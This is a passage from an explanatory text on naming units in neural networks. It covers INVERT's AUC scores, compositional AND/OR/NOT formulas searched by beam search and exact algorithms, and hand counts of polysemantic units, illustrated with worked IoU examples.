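Another way to avoid the activation threshold is to use only the order of the activations. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which scores a concept by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. A score of 1 means every image with the concept ranks above every image without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

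For example, suppose the unit's activations are 5 and 2 for two images with dogs, and 3, 1 and 0 for three images without. If we pair each dog image with each image without a dog, the dog image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Doubling all of the activations would not change the AUC, and there is no threshold above which the unit counts as firing. INVERT also needs only a list of the concepts in each image, not their outlines, and it can combine concepts into formulas.

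Bykov and colleagues worry that the small IoUs in network dissection could be due to chance, so INVERT also gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the concept had no relation to the unit's activations. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

This test is less strict when the label is chosen as the best of many candidates. Bykov and colleagues used 1,473 ImageNet concepts, so at their significance level of 0.05, about 74 would pass by chance for a unit unrelated to any of them. The best concept's p-value is convincing only if it is far below 0.05 or remains significant after correcting for the number of concepts.

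Bykov and colleagues also compared INVERT with network dissection on output units, where the correct name is known. For three classifiers trained on ImageNet, INVERT named 73 to 87 per cent of the units correctly, against 19 to 20 per cent for network dissection. But as in the comparison with CLIP-Dissect, these units gave network dissection no location information, and the concept masks also had to be made from rectangular boxes. On two networks that label individual pixels, where outlines are useful, the gap was small for one (98.8 against 95.1 per cent) and absent for the other (95.2 per cent for both methods).

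INVERT replaces the activation threshold with a different setting. The highest AUC usually goes to a narrow concept, such as a single ImageNet category with 50 images, because it is easier for a unit to rank a few similar images at the top than a large and varied group. To get broader labels, Bykov and colleagues require the label to apply to at least a minimum share of images. The label for unit 88 in ResNet-18 changes as this minimum rises:

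| Label for unit 88 | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The second label comes from a minimum of 0.5 per cent and the third from a minimum of 1 per cent. All three describe large vehicles, so the choice matters less here than it did for the lamp unit, whose label became "ceiling" when the threshold changed. But the user still has to decide how broad the label should be, and can't do that by picking the highest AUC, because AUC is highest for the narrowest label. A unit that responds to large vehicles in general would score higher for a few kinds of truck than for large vehicles as a whole.

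## How are names built from AND, OR and NOT?

Network dissection labels a unit with a single concept, while Mu and Andreas label it with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A formula picks out a set of pixels just as a single concept does, so they can score it with the same IoU.

### Formulas as masks

The logic applies to each pixel separately. A pixel is in the mask of "lamp OR candlestick" if it has either label, and in the mask of "lamp AND yellow" if it has both. It is in the mask of "lamp AND NOT yellow" if it is labeled "lamp" but not "yellow".

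AND is most useful for joining concepts from different categories. Few pixels belong to two objects, so "lamp AND bed" has an almost empty mask. But every pixel has a colour, and a scene label covers the whole photograph. Two of the units that Mu and Andreas studied had the formula "living room AND (sofa OR cushion)", which covers the sofas and cushions in photographs of living rooms. Two others had "street AND sky AND white", which covers white skies in photographs of streets. NOT usually appears with AND, because "NOT yellow" on its own would cover most of a typical photograph.

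The study examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The probe dataset was the ADE20K part of Broden, with 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts and colours. As before, a unit fired where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. Using a single collection avoids the need for network dissection's rule of counting only the images with labels from the concept's category. It isn't clear which images that rule would include for "living room AND sofa", whose concepts come from two categories.

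### When another concept raises the score

The toy unit from the earlier sections fires on 500 pixels, including 120 of the 400 lamp pixels, for an IoU of 0.154. Suppose candlesticks cover 200 other pixels, and the unit fires on 80 of them. Suppose also that 150 of the 600 lamp and candlestick pixels are in photographs of streets, and the unit fires on only 10 of those 150.

| Formula | Pixels in the formula | Of these, pixels where the unit fires | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
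|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 400 | 120 | 780 | 0.154 |
| lamp OR candlestick | 600 | 200 | 900 | 0.222 |
| (lamp OR candlestick) AND NOT street | 450 | 190 | 760 | 0.250 |

OR raises the score here by covering more of the places where the unit fires. AND NOT raises it by removing pixels where the unit mostly doesn't fire, though it does fire at 10 of them.

A simple rule determines whether a concept helps. Let $I$ be the number of pixels in both masks and $U$ the number in either, so that the current IoU is $I/U$. Suppose OR adds $a$ pixels where the unit fires and $b$ pixels where it doesn't. The intersection grows by $a$. The union grows only by $b$, because the other new pixels were already in the unit mask. The score therefore rises if

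$$\frac{I + a}{U + b} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

For candlesticks, $a/b$ is 80/120 = 0.67, above the IoU of 0.154 for "lamp" alone. The rule reverses for AND NOT. If it removes $a$ pixels where the unit fires and $b$ where it doesn't, the score rises when $a/b$ is below the current IoU. For streets, $a/b$ is 10/140 = 0.07, below the current IoU of 0.222.

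The removal rule also applies to AND. In the earlier example, light bulbs covered 100 pixels of the lamps, and the unit fired on 60 of them. "Lamp AND bulb" removes every other lamp pixel, including 60 where the unit fires and 240 where it doesn't. The ratio of these, 0.25, is above the score for "lamp", 0.154, so the score falls to 0.111. "Lamp OR bulb" leaves the score unchanged because the mask for "lamp" already includes every bulb pixel.

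At an IoU of 0.06, adding a concept raises the score if the unit fires on about 6 per cent of the pixels it adds. That is more than ten times the unit's average rate, so the match is unlikely to be chance, but the unit still does not fire on the other 94 per cent. The threshold rises with the score. At an IoU of 0.25, the unit has to fire on more than 20 per cent of the added pixels.

### Growing a formula one concept at a time

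With 1,105 concepts and three connectives (OR, AND and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts, and vastly more with ten. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which follows only the most promising formulas:

1. Score all 1,105 concepts and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every concept with each connective. This gives up to 10 × 3 × 1,105 = 33,150 new formulas. Score them and keep the ten best.
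3. Repeat the second step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Keeping ten formulas instead of one matters because the best single concept isn't always part of the best longer formula. For unit 23, the best concept is "kitchen", with an IoU of 0.046, but the best formula of three concepts is "youth hostel OR stove OR galley", with 0.058. For unit 32, the best concept is "red" and the best formula is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which raises the IoU from about 0.045 to 0.058. A search that kept only the top concept would have to build on "kitchen" and "red", so it would miss both formulas.

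The average IoU over the 512 units was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 per cent. Gains beyond ten concepts were small. Much of the increase comes from the first three concepts. Mu and Andreas list results for units 0 to 39 without selecting them, and for 35 of these the scores average 0.055 with one concept, 0.082 with three and 0.095 with ten. Later studies have mostly stopped at three, which also makes the formulas easier to read. A higher score may not make a formula a better explanation, and even at an IoU of 0.099, about nine in ten of the pixels covered by either mask are covered by only one of them.

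Unit 106 clearly shows what the extra concepts add. Network dissection names it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula uses OR to join bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and AND NOT to exclude football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. This seems a much better description than "bullring", which was probably the sports ground whose label best matched the size and position of the unit's mask.

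Even with this exception, the formula is compatible with a unit that responds to football fields, only less than to tennis courts. AND NOT can only remove pixels that the rest of the formula includes, which here are presumably pitches in photographs labelled as football fields. By the rule above, if the IoU was about 0.15 when the search added this clause, the clause would have raised it even if the unit fired on up to 13 per cent of the removed pixels, which is 26 times the unit's average rate of 0.5 per cent.

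Long formulas sometimes use a concept twice. For unit 3, the label "auditorium" has an IoU of 0.094, while a ten-concept formula reaches 0.230. The formula includes auditoriums, theatres and conference centres, excludes ceilings, adds blackboards, excludes floors, adds lecture rooms and then excludes ceilings again. The second exclusion is necessary because "lecture room" covers whole photographs and so brings ceilings back into the mask. Mu and Andreas describe this unit as a detector of screens, and a screen takes up a larger share of the remaining area once ceilings and floors are removed from photographs of theatres.

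Formulas also distinguish units that share a single-concept name. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units and "house" for 12, and only 42 per cent of the single-concept names belonged to just one unit. That share rose to 97 per cent with three concepts and 100 per cent with ten. Mu and Andreas see this as evidence that the units are more specialised than network dissection suggests. They may be right, but with billions of possible formulas, even two nearly identical units would probably get different ones, because a difference of a few pixels could change the last concept in the formula.

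### Scoring fewer formulas

Beam search is slow because it compares the masks pixel by pixel for every formula it considers. When La Rosa and colleagues ran it on 100 units of a ResNet-18 with formulas of up to three concepts, it scored an average of 39,656 formulas and took more than an hour per unit. They wanted formulas for five activation ranges, so they needed a faster method.

Their solution, the Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic (MMESH), makes a quick estimate of the highest IoU that a formula could have. The search then calculates the exact IoU only for formulas whose estimate is high enough to compete with those already scored. The estimate uses three things that the search can look up for each image:

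- the number of pixels that each concept covers
- the number of those pixels where the unit fires
- two rectangles for each concept, the largest that fits inside its mask and the smallest that encloses it

Suppose that in one photograph the unit fires on 100 pixels. A lamp covers 80 pixels, 40 of them where the unit fires, and a candlestick covers 60, 30 of them where it fires. "Lamp OR candlestick" can share at most 40 + 30 = 70 pixels with the unit mask. If the rectangles around the two objects don't touch, the objects can't overlap, so the formula covers 80 + 60 = 140 pixels and its IoU is at most 70/(100 + 140 − 70) = 0.41. Without the rectangles, the estimate would have to assume that the candlestick might lie entirely within the lamp's mask. The formula might then cover only 80 pixels, which gives an estimate of 70/(100 + 80 − 70) = 0.64. The actual method adds up these quantities over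 all images before dividing.

La Rosa and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helps:

| Information used for the estimate | Formulas scored per unit, on average |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary beam search) | 39,656 |
| Concept sizes | 23,602 |
| Concept sizes and overlaps with the unit | 5,990 |
| Concept sizes, overlaps and rectangles (MMESH) | 129 |

The time per unit fell below two minutes. The number of formulas varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 712 for MMESH, so a few units must have needed thousands.

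MMESH returns the same formula as ordinary beam search, because its estimate is never below the true IoU and so it never discards the formula that beam search would choose. This means it misses any good formula that beam search misses. It can also be slower. In a later test on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with only 25 concepts, La Rosa and Gilpin found that MMESH took about 10 seconds per unit and ordinary beam search about 3. With so few formulas to score, computing the estimates probably takes longer than the scoring they avoid.

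### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that score badly alone, even if they would score well together. Suppose a unit responds to snowy mountains and fires on 500 pixels. Mountains cover 5,000 pixels, including 400 of those 500, so "mountain" has an IoU of 400/5,100 = 0.08. White covers 20,000 pixels, including 450 of the 500, so "white" has an IoU of 450/20,050 = 0.02. White mountains cover 600 pixels, including 380 of the 500, so "mountain AND white" has an IoU of 380/720 = 0.53. But if ten other concepts score above 0.08, beam search drops both "mountain" and "white" at the first step and never tests the pair.

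The only sure way to avoid this is to consider every formula. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that this takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for formulas of up to three concepts. That is about 23,000 operations for each of the 12 billion formulas, roughly enough to compare two masks for one small image, so the real number for a whole dataset is probably much higher. They also estimate that an exhaustive search would take 400 million hours at 0.005 seconds per formula. This seems too high, apparently because it multiplies the time per formula by the number of operations instead of the number of formulas. Multiplying by the number of formulas gives almost two years for a single unit, which is still impractical.

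Their algorithm, first published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, finds the best formula without scoring every one. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower bounds on the IoU of any formula that could be built from it. If the upper bound is too low, the algorithm discards all of those formulas.

The toy unit's "ceiling" shows how an upper bound lets the search discard formulas. The unit fires on 300 of the 10,000 ceiling pixels, and any formula that extends "ceiling" with OR alone keeps the other 9,700. Even if the added concepts covered the rest of the unit mask perfectly, the IoU couldn't exceed 500/(500 + 9,700) = 0.049. "(Lamp OR candlestick) AND NOT street" scores 0.25, so the search can discard all these formulas. It can't discard formulas that extend "ceiling" with AND, because AND could at best remove all 9,700 pixels where the unit doesn't fire and keep the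 300 where it does, for an IoU of 300/500 = 0.6.

Lower bounds let the search discard formulas before calculating any exact scores. If "lamp OR candlestick" scores at least 0.20 and "ceiling OR fence" scores at most 0.18, the search drops "ceiling OR fence".

The bounds have to be tight for this to work. One of the two ways La Rosa and Gilpin tighten them is to count pixels with one label separately from pixels with several. If a pixel's only label is "lamp", adding "OR candlestick" or "AND NOT candlestick" to "lamp" keeps it, and adding "AND candlestick" removes it. The result is uncertain only for pixels with several labels, because it depends on whether the two concepts cover the same ones.

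The search uses dataset totals to decide which formulas to consider, then calculates tighter bounds image by image for the most promising ones. Suppose the unit fires on 100 lamp pixels and no yellow pixels in one photograph, and on 100 yellow pixels and no lamp pixels in another. Based on the totals, "lamp AND yellow" could share up to 100 pixels with the unit mask, but the image-by-image limit is 0 in both photographs. The search stops when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

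The guarantee applies only to formulas that use each concept once and add concepts one at a time. This excludes formulas like the one for unit 3, which uses "ceiling" twice. It also excludes "(lamp AND bedroom) OR (candlestick AND church)", which joins two pairs, although beam search can't build that formula either.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared their algorithm with beam search on three networks trained on scenes. They used Broden as the probe dataset and allowed formulas of up to three concepts. The IoUs in the table are averages over the units for which the two searches returned different formulas.

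| Network | Units with different formulas | Units where beam search had a lower IoU | IoU, beam search | IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

La Rosa and Gilpin count every formula that differs from the best one as a failure of beam search. But some of these formulas use the same concepts and have the same IoU, with the connectives arranged differently. In those cases beam search did find the highest score, which is why the third column is lower than the second for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161.

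The differences in score are tiny. In ResNet-18, a gain of 0.004 for 9 per cent of the units raises the layer's average by less than 0.0004, so beam search is good enough for comparing networks' average scores. It is less reliable for describing a single unit, because 73 to 93 per cent of the differing formulas contained different concepts. Many of these involved AND or AND NOT, as the snowy mountains example suggests.

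The arrangement of the connectives can matter too. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Under beam search's formula, the unit responds to sinks only if they are white, but under the best formula, it responds to sinks of any colour.

These figures may overstate the problem for the original method, because La Rosa and Gilpin kept only the five best formulas at each step, while Mu and Andreas kept ten. A wider beam should miss fewer formulas, though it might not have found these.

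The optimal algorithm took an average of 96 minutes to find the best formula for a ResNet-18 unit, about as long as ordinary beam search, which considers far fewer formulas. Beam search with a version of the new bounds took about two minutes. At these speeds, the 512 units of the layer would take about 34 days with the optimal algorithm and less than a day with the faster beam search, on one graphics card. Because the optimal algorithm is slowest for units with low scores, La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal algorithm only for units that match some concept reasonably well.

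### A clause that no image tests

Even a formula with the highest possible score can imply something that no image in the dataset tests. Beam search gave one unit the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". "Ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and no photograph in the dataset has both, so "NOT dining room" excludes only flowers. The formula implies that the unit would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, but the dataset has no image that could show this.

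The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", while beam search's formula excluded dining rooms from both "flower" and "ball pit". The two formulas have the same mask on this dataset, and therefore the same IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the difference to beam search's inability to revise earlier choices. Once it has joined "ball pit" and "flower", it can't exclude dining rooms from only one of them.

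The toy formula "(lamp OR candlestick) AND NOT street" could have the same flaw. If none of the candlesticks are in photographs of streets, all 150 pixels that "NOT street" removes belong to lamps. The formula "(lamp AND NOT street) OR candlestick" would then also score 0.25, and it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the unit ignores candlesticks in streets.

Guaranteeing the highest IoU doesn't solve this, because the misleading formula can tie with the clear one. Checking which concepts appear together would be more direct. The optimal algorithm already records which pairs of concepts share any pixels, and uses this to reject pointless formulas such as "ball pit AND NOT dining room". It doesn't reject "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", because some flowers are in dining rooms. One could run the check on each concept in a formula separately and warn the reader about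 any exclusion that has no effect on that concept.

### Operators for position

Pixel-by-pixel logic can't express the relative positions of objects. For example, "lamp AND bed" doesn't mean a lamp next to a bed. The closest formula is something like "lamp AND bedroom", which also covers lamps on the far side of the room. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work, and in 2022 Harth added operators for relative position, including CLOSE-TO.

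Other additions change which concepts a formula can use. For a network that compares sentences, Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with the five words that a separate word-similarity model rates closest to it in meaning. It does for words roughly what Massidda and Bacciu's hierarchy does for objects. Each new operator also enlarges the search. A fourth connective would raise the number of three-concept formulas from about 12 billion to about 22 billion.

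## What do the formulas show about units that respond to several things?

Three of the units that Mu and Andreas examined have the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub". These units fire on several kinds of object, all of them bathroom fittings. Another unit has the formula "badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine", and it is hard to see what eroded hills, conifers and gambling machines have in common. Network dissection gives each unit one word, so it can't show that a unit responds to seemingly unrelated things. A formula can show this, but it doesn't establish whether the concepts are related, because the IoU of an OR is the same either way.

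### Sorting 128 units by hand

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of the layer's 512 units, each alongside its ten-concept formula, to find out how many respond to unrelated things.

| Judgement | Units | Example (shortened formula or theme) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent to the eye and in words | 50 | towers, bathrooms |
| Coherent to the eye but not in words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
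| Specialisation, of the form L1 AND NOT L2 | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

They considered 88 units, or 69 per cent, to have learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Because they inspected only a quarter of the layer, sampling error could have moved these shares by about 7 percentage points either way.

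For 28 of the meaningful units, the images shared a visible theme that the words in the formula did not express. Mu and Andreas interpret "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails. Broden has no label for rails, so the search combined labels for objects that have them.

The ten specialised units respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. A formula with AND NOT doesn't always belong to a specialised unit. Unit 10 has the formula "(highway OR cultivated field) AND NOT sky", but Mu and Andreas call it polysemantic, a mixture of mountains and highways. "Highway" is a scene label that covers the whole photograph, so "NOT sky" may mostly remove the sky from the mask.

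Mu and Andreas also give their readings of units 0 to 39, which they did not select. For 37 of these, the readings and the scores of the three-concept formulas are as follows:

| Reading | Units | Average IoU with three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent to the eye and in words | 15 | 0.10 |
| Coherent to the eye but not in words | 9 | 0.07 |
| Polysemantic | 13 | 0.07 |

The share of polysemantic units, 35 per cent, is close to that in the random sample. Units whose theme has no word get about the same IoU as units that seem to have no theme, so a reader can't use a low score to tell the two kinds apart. These groups are small, but it makes sense that both would score badly. A unit that fires only on a cradle's rails misses most of the cradle, as would a unit with a patchy response to cradles.

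### What an OR can mean

The following formulas all have the same form, but Mu and Andreas read them very differently:

| Unit | Three-concept formula | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers | fences, horizontal lines |
| 32 | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | red things |
| 37 | airplane cabin OR subway interior OR berth | empty halls and rooms |
| 38 | lighthouse OR bullring OR batter's box | things on grass |
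| 21 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | bookcases and fire stations (polysemantic) |
| 18 | badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine | rocks, forests and other things (polysemantic) |

Missing vocabulary explains unit 14, but it can't explain unit 32, because "red" is on the list and is the unit's best single concept. Yet the formula of three places scores higher without including red. The likely reason is the size limit on IoU, since red pixels probably cover far more area than the unit's mask. So a formula can leave out what a unit responds to even when the right word is available.

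If the reading "things on grass" is correct, unit 38 responds to a relation between an object and its surroundings. AND can't express that relation, so the search can only list things that often stand on grass.

The other concepts in an OR formula can also clarify what a unit responds to. Two units have the formula "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine" and two others have "pool table OR golf course OR fairway". The golf units may respond to flat green surfaces and the arcade units to something about games rooms or brightly lit machines, though this is only a guess. With single-word labels, all four units could have been named "pool table".

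In the network that compares sentences, a unit can respond to several concepts because they predict the same answer. The network classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. One unit fires when the second sentence contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and its connection weights make "contradiction" more likely. These activities don't have much in common, but Mu and Andreas note that such verbs often go with a particular answer in the data. A unit in an image network could similarly respond to two unrelated objects because both are evidence for the same scene.

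A formula may also include a concept that the unit rarely responds to, because adding a concept raises a low score even if the unit fires on only a small share of the added pixels. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, mistakes by the unit and concepts missing from Broden could account for behaviour that their formulas leave unexplained. Noise and mistakes could also add a stray concept to a formula. A unit that fires on a few slot machines because they resemble something else is a somewhat unreliable detector, unlike a unit that responds to slot machines as strongly as to rocks.

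The interpretation of a unit also depends on the maximum formula length. With three concepts, unit 16 has the formula "ice skating rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym", which suggests a detector of sports halls. The ten-concept formula adds windmills, hangars, fire escapes and subway corridors, and Mu and Andreas call the unit polysemantic. Unit 36 begins as "boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier". Its longer formula adds lighthouses, water towers and roller coasters, and they read it as a detector of complex white structures. From the short formulas alone, both units would seem to respond to concepts with related meanings.

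### How to tell the readings apart

The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" doesn't show whether the unit detects rails or responds separately to three kinds of object. The most direct test is to show the network rails without any of the three objects, such as a garden fence with upright bars. The unit should fire on the fence if it detects rails, but not if it responds separately to the three objects.

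The opposite test uses the objects without the shared feature. The rails reading gains support if the unit doesn't fire on a cradle with solid sides. For the unit that fires on things on grass, the test images would be a lighthouse on bare rock and an empty lawn. If the unit fires on the empty lawn, that would mean it detects grass. If it fires on the lighthouse on rock, the surroundings don't matter. If it fires only when both object and grass are present, "things on grass" is a good description. The probe dataset may already have some of these images, but someone has to look for them, because IoU is computed over all the images together and doesn't separate these cases.

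A third option is to add new concepts to the vocabulary. Suppose the unit fires on 500 pixels, and 230 of these are among the 3,000 pixels of cradles, buses and fire escapes. The formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" then has an IoU of 230/3,270 = 0.07. Annotators then outline every rail in the dataset, 900 pixels in all. If the unit fires on 350 of them, "rail" has an IoU of 350/1,050 = 0.33 and describes the unit better than the formula does. If it fires on only 60, "rail" has an IoU of 60/1,340 = 0.04, and the unit probably isn't a rail detector.

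The typed words of La Rosa and Gilpin make this cheap to try, but a person still has to think of the word first.

Without such tests, the 69 and 31 per cent figures could be wrong in either direction. Inspectors can miss a feature that a unit's concepts share. For example, Mu and Andreas call unit 21 polysemantic, and its ten-concept formula includes bookcases, video shops, garage doors and fire stations. But shelves of books and a row of panelled garage doors are both grids of rectangles, so the unit might be a grid detector. I'd test it on an ordinary grid before counting it as a mixture.

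People can also find a pattern where there isn't one. Unit 27's formula includes cockpits, waves, viaducts, tents, dams, fountains and ice, and Mu and Andreas read it as "dome-like things". That may be right, but with ten concepts and a few strongly activating images, some description usually fits most of them. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and cars is better evidence of polysemanticity, because Olah and colleagues looked for a shared feature and did not find one.

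### Why one count gives 31 per cent and another 85

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, in the same layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They found that about 85 per cent were polysemantic and about 15 per cent fired for related concepts at every level of activation. The earlier figure of 31 per cent measures something different, so the two results don't conflict.

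Mu and Andreas judged one formula per unit, for the top 0.5 per cent of activations. La Rosa and colleagues judged five, one for each activation range, and counted a unit as polysemantic unless all of its labels were related. Their example of a polysemantic unit, number 368, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so someone who looked only at the highest range would see just part of its behaviour.

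Having five chances to fail can greatly increase the share of units that count as polysemantic. Suppose, for illustration, that each range had a 31 per cent chance of mixing unrelated things, independently of the others. All five ranges would then be free of mixtures in 0.69⁵ = 16 per cent of units, and the other 84 per cent would count as polysemantic. The close match with 85 per cent is a coincidence. The ranges of one unit are surely not independent, which would lower the figure, and labels must also be related across ranges, which would raise it. But the calculation shows that a stricter rule could produce a gap of this size even if the units' highest activations are as coherent as Mu and Andreas found.

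The formulas also differ in length, which has the opposite effect. La Rosa and colleagues allowed three concepts per formula instead of ten, so each formula had less room for an unrelated concept such as unit 16's windmill. In total, though, they could compare up to 15 concepts per unit.

The default labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey", are another complication, because 93 per cent of the units had one in their lowest range. La Rosa and colleagues don't explain how they treated these labels, but they probably disregarded at least some of them, because 15 per cent of units passed. If the default labels had counted as unrelated to the rest, at most about 7 per cent could have. Labels for the middle ranges can also describe an object's surroundings, so a unit that detects one kind of object could look polysemantic because of whatever tends to be next to it.

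La Rosa and colleagues warn that their evaluation is subjective and their numbers only indicative, and the same applies to the earlier inspection. Neither study reports how often two people agreed on whether a unit's concepts were related. The 85 per cent figure is especially sensitive to disagreement, because one doubtful label out of five is enough to change the verdict on a unit. Unit 368 might detect something like crossing struts, which windmills and fairground rides both have, though it is harder to see how closets would fit.

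### Concepts spread over several units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked how many units a network needs to represent one concept, rather than how many concepts one unit responds to. Instead of choosing the best single filter for a concept, they learned a weight for each filter in a layer and used the weighted combination to predict which pixels belong to the concept.

They found that most concepts need several filters, and that many filters help to represent more than one concept. They also argue that studies of the strongest responses are biased towards easily interpreted filters, which may not be typical of the layer.

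When a concept is spread across several units, its name can fit a combination of them better than any one unit. Suppose lamps cover 400 pixels. Unit A fires on 300 of these and on 300 pixels of windows, while unit B fires on 300 lamp pixels and 300 pixels of plates. Each has an IoU of 300/700 = 0.43 for "lamp". If both units fire together on 240 lamp pixels and nowhere else, a combination that requires both to fire has an IoU of 240/400 = 0.60.

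If formulas describe unit A as "lamp OR window" and unit B as "lamp OR plate", both units are polysemantic, but a later layer that uses both can pick out lamps without confusing them with windows or plates. A unit that responds to several things is therefore not evidence that the network confuses them. Naming unit A "lamp" is also misleading if it suggests that the network stores its information about lamps there. Removing unit A might do little harm if several other units respond to lamps too. A layer with no lamp unit may still represent lamps well, and Mu and Andreas warn against taking the absence of an explanation as proof that a network does not encode a concept.

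They concede that explaining units one at a time can't detect concepts distributed over several units, which they call a fundamental limit. But they also see an advantage in studying single units, since a unit is already part of the network, while a weighted combination may work well partly because of the extra training that produced it.

Counting the concepts that a filter helps represent can exaggerate how mixed the filter is, as an OR formula can, for the same reason. A rail detector, for example, would count as serving three concepts because it would help outline cradles, buses and fire escapes. Mu and Andreas cite *Net2Vec* for the finding that few units detect more than ten concepts, which fits their own observation that extending formulas beyond length ten adds little.

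### Giving each unit several descriptions

If one name is too few, a method could give each unit a list of separate descriptions. Kopf and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. The method has no image masks, but it deals with the same question of whether a neuron responds to one thing or several:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of the neuron's average activations.
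2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and use k-means to divide the excerpts into five groups.
3. Give a large language model the 20 most activating excerpts from each group and ask it to summarise what they have in common.

OpenAI researchers had labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to respond to one thing. But PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

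Kopf and colleagues tested each description by generating texts that matched it and comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on control texts. The score is again the AUC, here the chance that a matching text activates the neuron more than a control text does. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that give only one description. It also includes features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will respond to only one thing.

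| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small dictionary features | Gemma Scope dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions is much better than the single description, but picking the best after seeing the scores gives PRISM an advantage. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still had an AUC of 0.65, while the average was 0.52. PRISM's best description therefore seems to beat chance by about 0.20, compared with 0.14 for the single description.

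The average AUC is more relevant to polysemanticity than the best AUC. If a neuron responded to five things and PRISM described them all correctly, each description should have a high AUC. An average of 0.65 with a best score of 0.85 suggests that several of the descriptions describe texts that barely activate the neuron. These scores are better evidence that one description is good than that the neuron has five separate roles.

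PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron that responds to one thing. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning and treat a neuron with dissimilar descriptions as polysemantic. This score correlated highly with human ratings, but the ratings came from one co-author judging six cases, which is little evidence. The score also has the same weakness as reading an OR in a formula, since it compares the descriptions and not whatever causes the activations. A rail detector described by cradles, buses and fire escapes would count as polysemantic because those descriptions are dissimilar.

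A feature's descriptions can be similar without being accurate. The Gemma Scope dictionary features had the most similar descriptions of any group, so by this measure they were the least polysemantic. They also had the lowest AUCs, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than dictionary features. The low AUCs may be partly due to the test, if generated texts rarely contain the exact context that activates a narrow feature.

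IoU could score dictionary features in an image network the same way it scores units, because each feature has a value at every location. But a feature whose best label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would need the same tests with fences and solid-sided cradles as a unit with that label.

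## Is a formula that scores higher a better explanation?

Mu and Andreas treat the rise in average IoU, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, as a sign that formulas explain units better. They report that the rise is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). But a unit's best score can't fall when the search allows longer formulas, so some rise was to be expected. The p-value doesn't show how much of the rise reflects what the units respond to.

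### Why the score can only rise

A limit of ten concepts still allows shorter formulas. If "lamp" scores 0.154 for a unit, it remains a candidate when longer formulas are allowed, so the winner scores at least 0.154. This also holds for beam search if it keeps the best shorter formulas alongside the new ones.

In practice the score almost always rises, because the search can choose from 1,105 concepts and, when the score is low, a concept added with OR needs only a little overlap with the unit's activations to raise it. A unit that responds to horizontal lines will overlap enough with many things that contain a few such lines.

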